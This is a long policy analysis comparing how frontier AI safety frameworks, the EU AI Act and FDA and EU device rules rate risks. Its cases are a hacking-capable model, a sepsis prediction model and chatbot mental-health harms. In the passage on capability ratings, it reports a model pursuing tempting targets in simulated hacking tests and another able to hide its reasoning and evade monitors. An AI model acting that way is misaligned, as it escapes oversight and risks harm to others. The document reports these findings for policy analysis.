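Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels for severe risks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" risks that arise at lower levels of ability. Google also sets alert thresholds to identify when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. That rule doesn't cover models that Google uses only in-house, although the Hugging Face breach began inside OpenAI. Google does check high-risk internal uses under its levels for AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions).

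The policies differ most in which dangers have a threshold:

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No, removed in 2025 | No | Yes |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models acting against their developers | Under research | Yes | Yes |

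If Anthropic had built Astra, the hacking results would not by themselves have crossed any of the four thresholds in its policy. Anthropic might still have restricted the model, since it has other safety rules and says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it.

The ratings also depend on competitors. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival.

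OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion shows how much a framework's entry criteria matter. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and now relies on other measures, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

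These criteria suit an engineered pathogen much better than years of disinformation, whose harm may be large but is cumulative and hard to count in deaths or dollars.

### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI does cover manipulation in a second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document warns that the older one "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", partly because it reflects OpenAI's own evolving practices. The definitions are far apart:

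| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 dead |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
| Does it have to be one incident? | Not stated | Yes |
| Manipulation | Left out | Included, but with no levels yet |

The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are higher than the Frontier Governance Framework's by a factor of at least 40 for people and at least 200 for money, so the two documents also imply different exchange rates between lives and money. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network that killed 300 people would be well above the Frontier Governance Framework's threshold but well below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for "severe harm".

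The lower bar for harm didn't lower the capability thresholds for hacking and biological weapons. In both areas, the top two of the three tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI apparently didn't calculate its thresholds from the numbers of deaths or dollars, because a change this large in those numbers should have moved the thresholds.

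OpenAI's use of two documents may also have legal consequences. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the one SB 53 requires, but the instruction to halt development at Critical comes from the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI ignored that instruction, California would probably need to show that it had also broken the Frontier Governance Framework.

Anthropic similarly gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning in its Responsible Scaling Policy, with threats to human existence as one example, and deals with SB 53's numerical definition in a separate document.

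### The same findings under event-based schemes

No authority has rated either finding as an incident. Apart from the first row, which gives the companies' own decisions, this table applies the published definitions as they stand now:

| Scheme | Claude Opus 4 and biology | Astra and hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's policy | ASL-3 safeguards | Critical |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Not a serious incident |
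| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Not a critical safety incident | Not a critical safety incident |
| OECD definitions | Perhaps a serious AI hazard | Perhaps a serious AI hazard |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System | Nothing to score | A score for each flaw Astra found, but none for Astra |

The OECD's hazard category comes closest to fitting this case because it covers events that could plausibly lead to harm, although a test result is not a typical event. California might still learn of such a finding from developers' regular summaries of their internal risk assessments.

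Waiting for an incident is a bad way to manage the worst harms. Regulators can learn from incidents when failures are small and frequent, as they do with car crashes, but the first report about an engineered pathogen might come after thousands of people had caught it. Capability ratings are the only ratings here that prompt a company to act before anyone is harmed, and with Astra they led to delays and stronger safeguards.

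But they measure what a model can do and not what it tends to do, which is a serious gap. After the breach, OpenAI built a simulated version of the hacking exam with tempting targets around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, even though it has the worse rating. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

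Event-based ratings cover what a model did, including behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Outsiders can also check them more easily. Hugging Face had its own logs of the breach, whereas outsiders mostly have to take a company's word for a capability rating. Event-based ratings also include harms far below the level that frontier policies address, such as the death of a single patient.

Lawmakers could narrow the gap between the two approaches by requiring developers to report when a model crosses a threshold, or when they can no longer rule out that it has. OpenAI did this voluntarily for Astra within a day, so the paperwork can't be very burdensome. But developers set their own thresholds, and one that didn't want to report could set them higher or test less thoroughly.

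## A medical AI misses a disease

The death of one patient is too small for frontier developers' policies to cover, but medical device regulators deal with such deaths all the time. They rate a device by assigning it a class before anyone uses it, and they rate an injury separately after it happens. Software that predicts sepsis gets both kinds of rating.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which also links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. An early warning could therefore save lives, but a patient could die if staff were waiting for a warning that never came.

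### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high score sets off an alert.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation, a test by people outside the company, using more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. That means that out of every 1,000 hospital stays, roughly 180 had an alert, and about 22 of those involved sepsis. Another 44 or so involved sepsis but had no alert. Doctors may well have spotted many of those 44 themselves, so the 67% doesn't measure how many patients with sepsis went untreated.

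Epic had reported better results. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, which found that some of the data the model relied on may enter the record only after doctors already suspect sepsis. This would make the model look accurate even though its predictions come too late to be of much use.

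Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They measured how often each version scored a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The new version got 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one got 0.65 to 0.84.

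The new version is clearly better, but it still misses many patients and raises many false alarms. The researchers set the alert level in each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases. At that setting, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts.

Even the 60% at the University of Michigan is generous, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour with no blood count available. They did this because the model isn't reliable that early without a count. The excluded patients were 30% of the sepsis cases there, and counting them as misses would lower the share that the model caught to about 42%.

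Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### Whether the FDA regulates it at all

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a class only to products that are legally medical devices. The law exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

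- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment;
- it works with medical information such as test results, patient records and treatment guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment;
- the professional can check the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that detects a life-threatening illness such as sepsis and raises an alert. The FDA says this software fails the third or fourth condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA is worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else.

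The FDA loosened other parts of this guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that recommends a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review notes that the FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The FDA also removed most of the wording under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, but urgency still counts against software under the fourth, so sepsis alerts remain devices.

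However, hospitals have long used sepsis software that the FDA never reviewed. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke* reports that earlier FDA guidance already treated sepsis alerts as devices, and that neither Epic's tool nor its competitor Cerner's had FDA clearance at the time. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) found such software still in routine use, and no public record of the FDA acting against a hospital for using it. In *Bridging the gap*, Corso, Kim and colleagues describe the FDA's enforcement as low-intensity and argue that it keeps existing practice in place.

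MedCity News (2026) reports that Bayesian Health was the first company to get FDA clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. If so, Epic's model was still running in hundreds of hospitals without clearance in spring 2026. The guidance is a non-binding interpretation of a binding law.

### The FDA's three classes

The FDA puts a device in the lowest class whose rules are enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective:

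- Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which include registration, proper labelling and reporting of injuries.
- Class II devices also need special controls written for that type of device. The maker usually has to show only that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and MedCity News (2021) reports that most decision-support tools are in this class.
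- Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, need full approval, normally based on clinical trials.

The FDA first classed sepsis software in April 2024, 11 months after Prenosis applied to sell its software, Sepsis ImmunoScore. No similar device was on the market, so the FDA (2024) had to choose a class without a precedent. It listed the risks, including that a patient could get too low a score and therefore "delayed or ineffective treatment", and matched each one to controls. Prenosis had to test the software on data from representative patients, separate from the data used to build it. It also had to keep checking the software's performance in real hospitals and warn users not to rely on the score alone. The FDA decided that these controls were enough and put the software in Class II.

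That decision covers later products of the same type. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's system as "substantially equivalent" on April 30, 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The FDA has apparently not classified Epic's model, but the model closely fits the published description of the type, so it would probably be Class II too.

Class II means that the FDA thinks special controls can keep the risk acceptable, not that it thinks a missed case would do only moderate harm. The controls also address the weaknesses that researchers found in Epic's model, such as accuracy that varies between hospitals.

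The FDA also had a rating for software at the time, called the level of concern, which did depend on how badly a failure could hurt someone. ImmunoScore's level was "moderate", according to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's summary. Under the FDA's guidance, "moderate" meant that a failure could lead to minor injury, and "major" meant that it could lead to death or serious injury, including through late or wrong information. It is hard to see how a sepsis tool fits "moderate", because delayed treatment can kill.

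### The international matrix

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators that includes the FDA and the European Commission, published a way to categorise medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the purpose of the software's output. The categories range from I (least impact on patients) to IV (greatest impact).

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
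|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The sepsis model falls in the "critical" row, because a patient with sepsis can die without timely treatment. The column is harder to choose. Software "drives" care if it helps with a diagnosis or picks up early signs of a disease, so that staff know what to do next. It "informs" care if it only gathers information or lists options and nobody needs to act on it soon. A sepsis alert is meant to make someone act soon but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor, so it "drives" care and the model belongs in category III.

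The IMDRF cannot enforce its matrix. The FDA refers developers to the matrix but doesn't use it to assign classes, and FDA Class III and IMDRF category III are unrelated. The EU has used the matrix much more.

### Rule 11 in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes, in order of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.

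Read literally, Rule 11 puts the sepsis model in Class III, because doctors use its output to decide whether to treat for sepsis, and a wrong decision could kill the patient. The rule has no criterion for how much the doctor relies on the software.

But official EU guidance on the rule includes a table, based on the IMDRF matrix, in which the class does depend on the software's role. For a critical condition, software that diagnoses it is in Class III, software that drives care is in Class IIb, and software that only informs care is in Class IIa. A sepsis alert would be in Class IIb. The guidance isn't binding, and there seems to be no public decision on Epic's model, so either class is defensible.

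The same software can therefore be in the middle class in the US and the top class in Europe. Under a literal reading of Rule 11, the class depends on the worst result of a bad decision, which is close to a severity rating, whereas the FDA bases the class on which controls would make the device safe enough.

In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed changing the device rules, including Rule 11. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that some software would move to a lower class and no longer need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to match classes more closely to clinical risk.

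The proposed rule would use the words "inform" and "drive". COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from an industry association, complains that these words and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. Manufacturers have an interest in a lenient rule, but the complaint is fair, because a sepsis tool's class could depend on a single verb. The proposal had apparently not become law by December 2026, so the existing Rule 11 still applies.

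### How a device class becomes a use tier

The EU AI Act doesn't rate medical software afresh. It mostly takes over the result from device law, in three steps:

1. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, and the Medical Device Regulation is one of them.
2. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.
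3. Device law requires a notified body's assessment for software in Class IIa and above. In Class I, the manufacturer normally assesses its own software.

The AI Act treats medical software in device Classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but not software in Class I. A sepsis model would therefore be high-risk whether it was in Class IIb or Class III. The Act also separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, which might cover a sepsis tool that ranks people in an emergency department.

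None of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet, because July's amendment to the Act, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. For AI in medical devices, they are due to apply from August 2, 2028, the later of the two new dates, according to Agent Liability EU (2026), which described the plan before it was adopted.

By then the duties may not apply to medical devices. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would also move device law from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, explains that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, although the Commission would have to take them into account in later device rules. The move is meant to spare manufacturers from having to comply with two sets of rules for one product, a problem that Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions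 for medical devices* describes.

The Digital Omnibus didn't make this change. Its full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), mentions the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery rules but not its medical device rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that the negotiators exempted machinery but not medical devices. If the December proposal passes, most high-risk duties could stop applying to a sepsis model, even though the model would be no safer or more dangerous than before.

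### Rating the harm in advance

Before selling a device, manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk the same way as the AI Act but leaves each manufacturer to define its own severity scale. A companion report gives an example with five severity levels. The sepsis examples in this table don't come from the standard.

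| Level | Meaning | With a sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or brief discomfort | An unnecessary blood test after a false alarm |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no treatment | A mild rash from an unnecessary antibiotic |
| Serious | Injury that needs medical or surgical treatment | Intensive care after a late diagnosis |
| Critical | Permanent impairment | Lasting kidney damage |
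| Catastrophic | Death | Death after a late diagnosis |

The manufacturer works through the events that lead from a fault to an injury. For a missed case, the model gives a patient with sepsis a low score, staff overlook the sepsis for several hours, and the patient dies. Suppose the model misses a case in 1 of every 25 hospital stays, staff overlook 1 in 20 of those cases, and 1 in 10 of the overlooked patients dies as a result. The probability of a death is then

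1/25 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/5,000 per stay.

These numbers are invented. The manufacturer could lower the first fraction with a better model and might lower the second with better training for staff, but neither would make the death less severe.

The manufacturer then compares the result with its own limit for acceptable risk. At one death per 5,000 stays, a hospital with 50,000 stays a year would have ten deaths a year, which few people would accept from a device with no benefit. The benefits matter too, because the same model might save more than ten patients by catching other cases early. Wong and colleagues (2026) did not set out to measure whether Epic's new version reduces deaths.

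### Rating a case that has happened

In the US, a manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days if its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury. Some cases that need urgent action must be reported within five working days. Hospitals also have reporting duties.

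EU medical device law also uses the term "serious incident" but defines it differently from the AI Act. Its definition covers incidents that led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. Manufacturers must report a serious threat to public health within 2 days, a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health within 10 days, and other serious incidents within 15 days. These rules would mostly replace the reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act, which for medical devices covers only infringements of fundamental rights.

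Here is how the published rules would apply to three patients whose sepsis the same model missed:

| | A nurse notices in time and the patient is unharmed | The patient needs intensive care but recovers | The patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA class | II | II | II |
| Rule 11 class | IIb or III | IIb or III | IIb or III |
| ISO 14971 example scale | No harm to rate | Serious | Catastrophic |
| FDA report | Perhaps a malfunction | Serious injury | Death |
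| EU device law | Perhaps a serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |

The class is the same for all three patients, because it belongs to the device. The severity changes because it belongs to the event.

The first column contains a near miss, and device regulators, unusually, require reports of some near misses. But a missed sepsis case may not qualify, because the FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. If a manufacturer states that its model catches 60% of cases, a model that misses 40% is working as described. A death or serious injury can still be reportable without a malfunction, because bad design counts as a possible cause.

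For a missed case to be reported, someone also has to notice that the software played a part. Staff can usually trace an injury to an infusion pump that delivers ten times the right dose. But if a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, the record shows a very ill patient and a late diagnosis, which also happens in hospitals without such software. A company that doesn't treat its product as a device also probably won't file device reports about it. The number of official reports therefore probably understates the harm from missed cases, perhaps by a lot.

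Outside device law, the death would count as a serious AI incident under the OECD's definitions if the model's failure contributed to it. The frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois wouldn't apply, because a sepsis model like this is not a frontier model.

### A tool that diagnoses and a tool that informs

Imagine two products that run the same model on the same records. One displays "This patient has sepsis". The other displays a risk score with the test results behind it and leaves the conclusion to the doctor. Applying the published texts gives these ratings:

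| Scheme | The tool that diagnoses | The tool that informs |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Class III unless the FDA decides otherwise, if doctors are meant to rely on it alone | Class II if it alerts staff to sepsis |
| IMDRF matrix | IV | II, or III if it prompts the next test or treatment |
| Rule 11, read literally | III | III |
| Rule 11, with the EU's guidance | III | IIa or IIb |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | High-risk | High-risk |

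The argument for a lower class is that a doctor can catch the software's mistakes. In the ISO 14971 example, a second check would reduce the share of cases missed by the software that staff also overlook. If that share fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, deaths would halve to 1 in 10,000 stays. This would lower the risk but not the severity of each death.

A doctor can do this only if there is time, and the FDA draws the line there in one of its comparisons. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary facts and test results. If the same software predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. The calculation may be nearly identical, but a doctor can think about the first prediction for a week. The time available to the doctor is a better basis for a lower class than the wording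 on the screen, and it explains why the FDA doesn't exempt a sepsis alert just because it only provides information.

The case for a lower class is also much stronger for false alarms than for missed patients. A doctor who receives a false alarm can examine the patient and disagree with it. When either product misses a patient, there is no alert to check. The FDA's description of automation bias includes failing to act because nothing prompted the person to. A doctor who has learned to wait for alerts will overlook the patient whether the product reports a diagnosis or a risk score.

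Manufacturers can reduce this problem through design. ImmunoScore shows "No Result" when it lacks the test results it needs, so a doctor can tell that the software hasn't ruled sepsis out. If software showed every patient's score, even a low one, along with any missing data, doctors could question the result, although busy staff might stop looking at this information.

A warning not to rely on the software alone is weaker protection. Both ImmunoScore and Bayesian Health's system carry one, as Innolitics shows for Bayesian Health's, but doctors with automation bias may still defer to the software despite the warning. The FDA already requires makers of sepsis software to show that users can interpret the results safely. Regulators could go further and have the same doctors work with both versions, then count how many sepsis patients they overlook with each. If they overlooked about as many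 with either version, the tool that only informs would not deserve a lower class.

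## A chatbot's conversations harm vulnerable users

Regulators class a sepsis model by its medical purpose, but ChatGPT has no such purpose. Some of its users still tell it about delusions or suicidal thoughts, and families have sued its maker, OpenAI, over deaths that followed such conversations. A scheme might rate the harm of each of those deaths, and also the distress of a far larger number of users who will never appear in a lawsuit.

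### One death and OpenAI's estimates

In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the suit blames the chatbot's design for the death. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026), which appears to describe the same suit, instead reports the claim that ChatGPT did not do enough to prevent the death. No court has yet tested these allegations.

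OpenAI had already responded in general terms to such suits that February in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), just after a court joined several of them into one proceeding. It asked people to reserve judgment because the cases involve "many factors and circumstances that are often not reflected in the initial filings". More suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight from state attorneys general in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, filed another that week over the death of a 15-year-old.

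For the wider population, the best figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week:

- about 0.07% of users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania;
- about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent;
- about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

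People sometimes merge the first two figures. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI counted separately. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the percentages still held, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so adding the totals would count some people twice.

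These numbers are uncertain, partly because the signs are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 would have the disease. A test that was right 99% of the time would find 99 of them, but it would also flag 9,999 healthy people.

The figures also don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone in a manic episode might get a helpful reply, or might have been just as ill without a chatbot. To estimate the harm, researchers would also need to know how often ChatGPT replies badly and how much a bad reply worsens someone's condition. In deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders judged 91% of an updated model's replies acceptable, up from 77%. But the clinicians who reviewed replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's post has no figure for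 how much a bad reply worsens someone's condition.

### The same harm under different schemes

No authority has published a rating of either harm under these schemes. The ratings in the table come from applying the schemes' published texts to the two harms. The EU AI Act rating assumes that the death happened in the EU.

| Scheme | One death | Distress among many users |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, use tier | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
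| EU AI Act, serious incident | Yes, if the conversations led to the death | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Far below "severe harm" | No threshold |
| State frontier laws | Far below the threshold | Not a single incident |
| State companion-chatbot laws | No severity level, but the family may be able to sue | No severity level |
| Harm scale | Physical harm | No category for psychological harm |

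Ordinary conversation isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The company mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could try to apply that ban to a chatbot, but would probably need to show that the chatbot exploited the user's vulnerability, not just that it handled it badly.

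The death is still a serious incident even though the chatbot is in a low tier, as with the spam filter that blocked a laboratory's urgent message, but Article 73 wouldn't require a report. However, ChatGPT runs on general-purpose models, and OpenAI would have to report the death to the AI Office if the model involved was one with systemic risk. The Code of Practice sets a 10-day deadline for that report.

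State lawmakers chose a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries because they wanted to cover disasters, whereas the EU's definition also covers harm to individuals. The thresholds differ in how many people must die or be seriously injured before a company has to tell the government, and neither implies that a suicide is a mild harm.

The 50 deaths must also come from a single incident. If 60 people died over a year after separate conversations, the state laws probably wouldn't count them together. A lawyer might argue that one faulty model update was a single incident that caused all 60 deaths, but the deaths would also have to result from a type of event the laws list, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon.

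Developers' frontier policies have a similar gap. None of the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns mental health. OpenAI tests for these harms separately. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, but the announcement gives no score that would stop a release.

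The harm scale in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) covers ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. A rater could record the suicide as physical harm, probably as an indirect effect, but months of delusion without physical injury don't fit any of the ten categories well.

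### Companion-chatbot laws

In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws differ in detail but generally cover telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

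The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, is a law that requires a company to have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a child, the chatbot must also, by default, suggest a break at least every three hours.

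It is unclear whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT. A California Legislature analysis contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the law's definition is based on what a chatbot can do, and includes one that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment suggests that ChatGPT does this for some people. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get states to adopt rules that exempt some of their key products.

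SB 243 has no severity levels. A company without a suicide protocol breaks the law whether or not anyone dies. Severity matters only if an injured person sues, because the court can award the person's actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law will provide little information about harm across the population. From July 2027, companies must report each year their protocols and how many times they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report deaths. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at detecting distress, or that it has more users.

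An earlier version of California's law would have produced better data. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required companies to report how often users or the chatbot brought up suicidal thoughts, and to pay for regular outside audits. The final law has neither requirement. It tells companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require them to report the measurements.

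States have kept adding rules, mainly for children. California passed limits on chatbot sessions in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York followed in October with restrictions that ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes as farther-reaching.

### A wellness product or a medical device

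Federal device law could in principle apply to a chatbot that people use for therapy. Whether it does depends mostly on intended use, which is the purpose the maker claims for its product. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January, gives examples of claims that software makers might make about stress and anxiety:

- Software that claims to manage stress is a wellness product. If it is low-risk, it isn't a device at all.
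- Software that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that these habits, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". This is still a wellness claim. CRS's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, a briefing from Congress's research service, explains that the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules on low-risk products of this kind.
- Software that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder is outside the wellness policy, so its maker can't use that policy to avoid device rules.

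Two apps could therefore hold the same conversation with the same anxious person, and only the one that claimed to treat an anxiety disorder would have to meet medical device rules.

A wellness product must also be low-risk. The FDA doesn't consider a product low-risk if it pierces the skin, is an implant or uses a technology that may endanger people without specific controls. The last criterion is broad enough to include psychological danger, including the danger that a chatbot could make someone suicidal. But all the FDA's examples of risky products involve physical harm, such as burns from lasers and infections from needles, and the guidance doesn't mention chatbots.

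General-purpose chatbots mostly aren't regulated as medical devices because their makers don't sell them for mental health. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's purview and that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The article also cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for mental health.

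The FDA has mostly discussed products that claim to provide treatment. Its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair opened the November 2025 meeting by explaining that it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The FDA's outside advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted good clinical evidence, a crisis plan and a clear statement that the chatbot wasn't a human therapist. When they discussed selling it without a prescription, they worried about self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

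In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper would rate a function by how far the software directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Covington also notes that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as for discussion only, so the existing boundary between device and non-device functions hasn't changed.

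Relying on the maker's stated purpose makes sense because people look for comfort in novels, search engines and phone calls to friends, and the FDA can't regulate everything that affects someone's mood. But OpenAI knows that many people in crisis use ChatGPT, because it has estimated how many, and it worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the replies. Treating that work as proof of a medical purpose would be a mistake, since companies would then have a reason to stop doing it. Lawmakers would do better to attach some safety duties to uses that a company knows are common, however it advertises the product. SB 243 partly does this by defining companion chatbots by what they can do.

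### The stress test

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for reporting AI incidents catch the incidents they should. They wrote their own set of eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance, then worked through ten incidents by hand. The criteria, in order, are:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military systems, rule it out?
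3. Is it one of a few events that always need escalation? These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors treat them as a group.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
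6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Could permanent damage in one country harm others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

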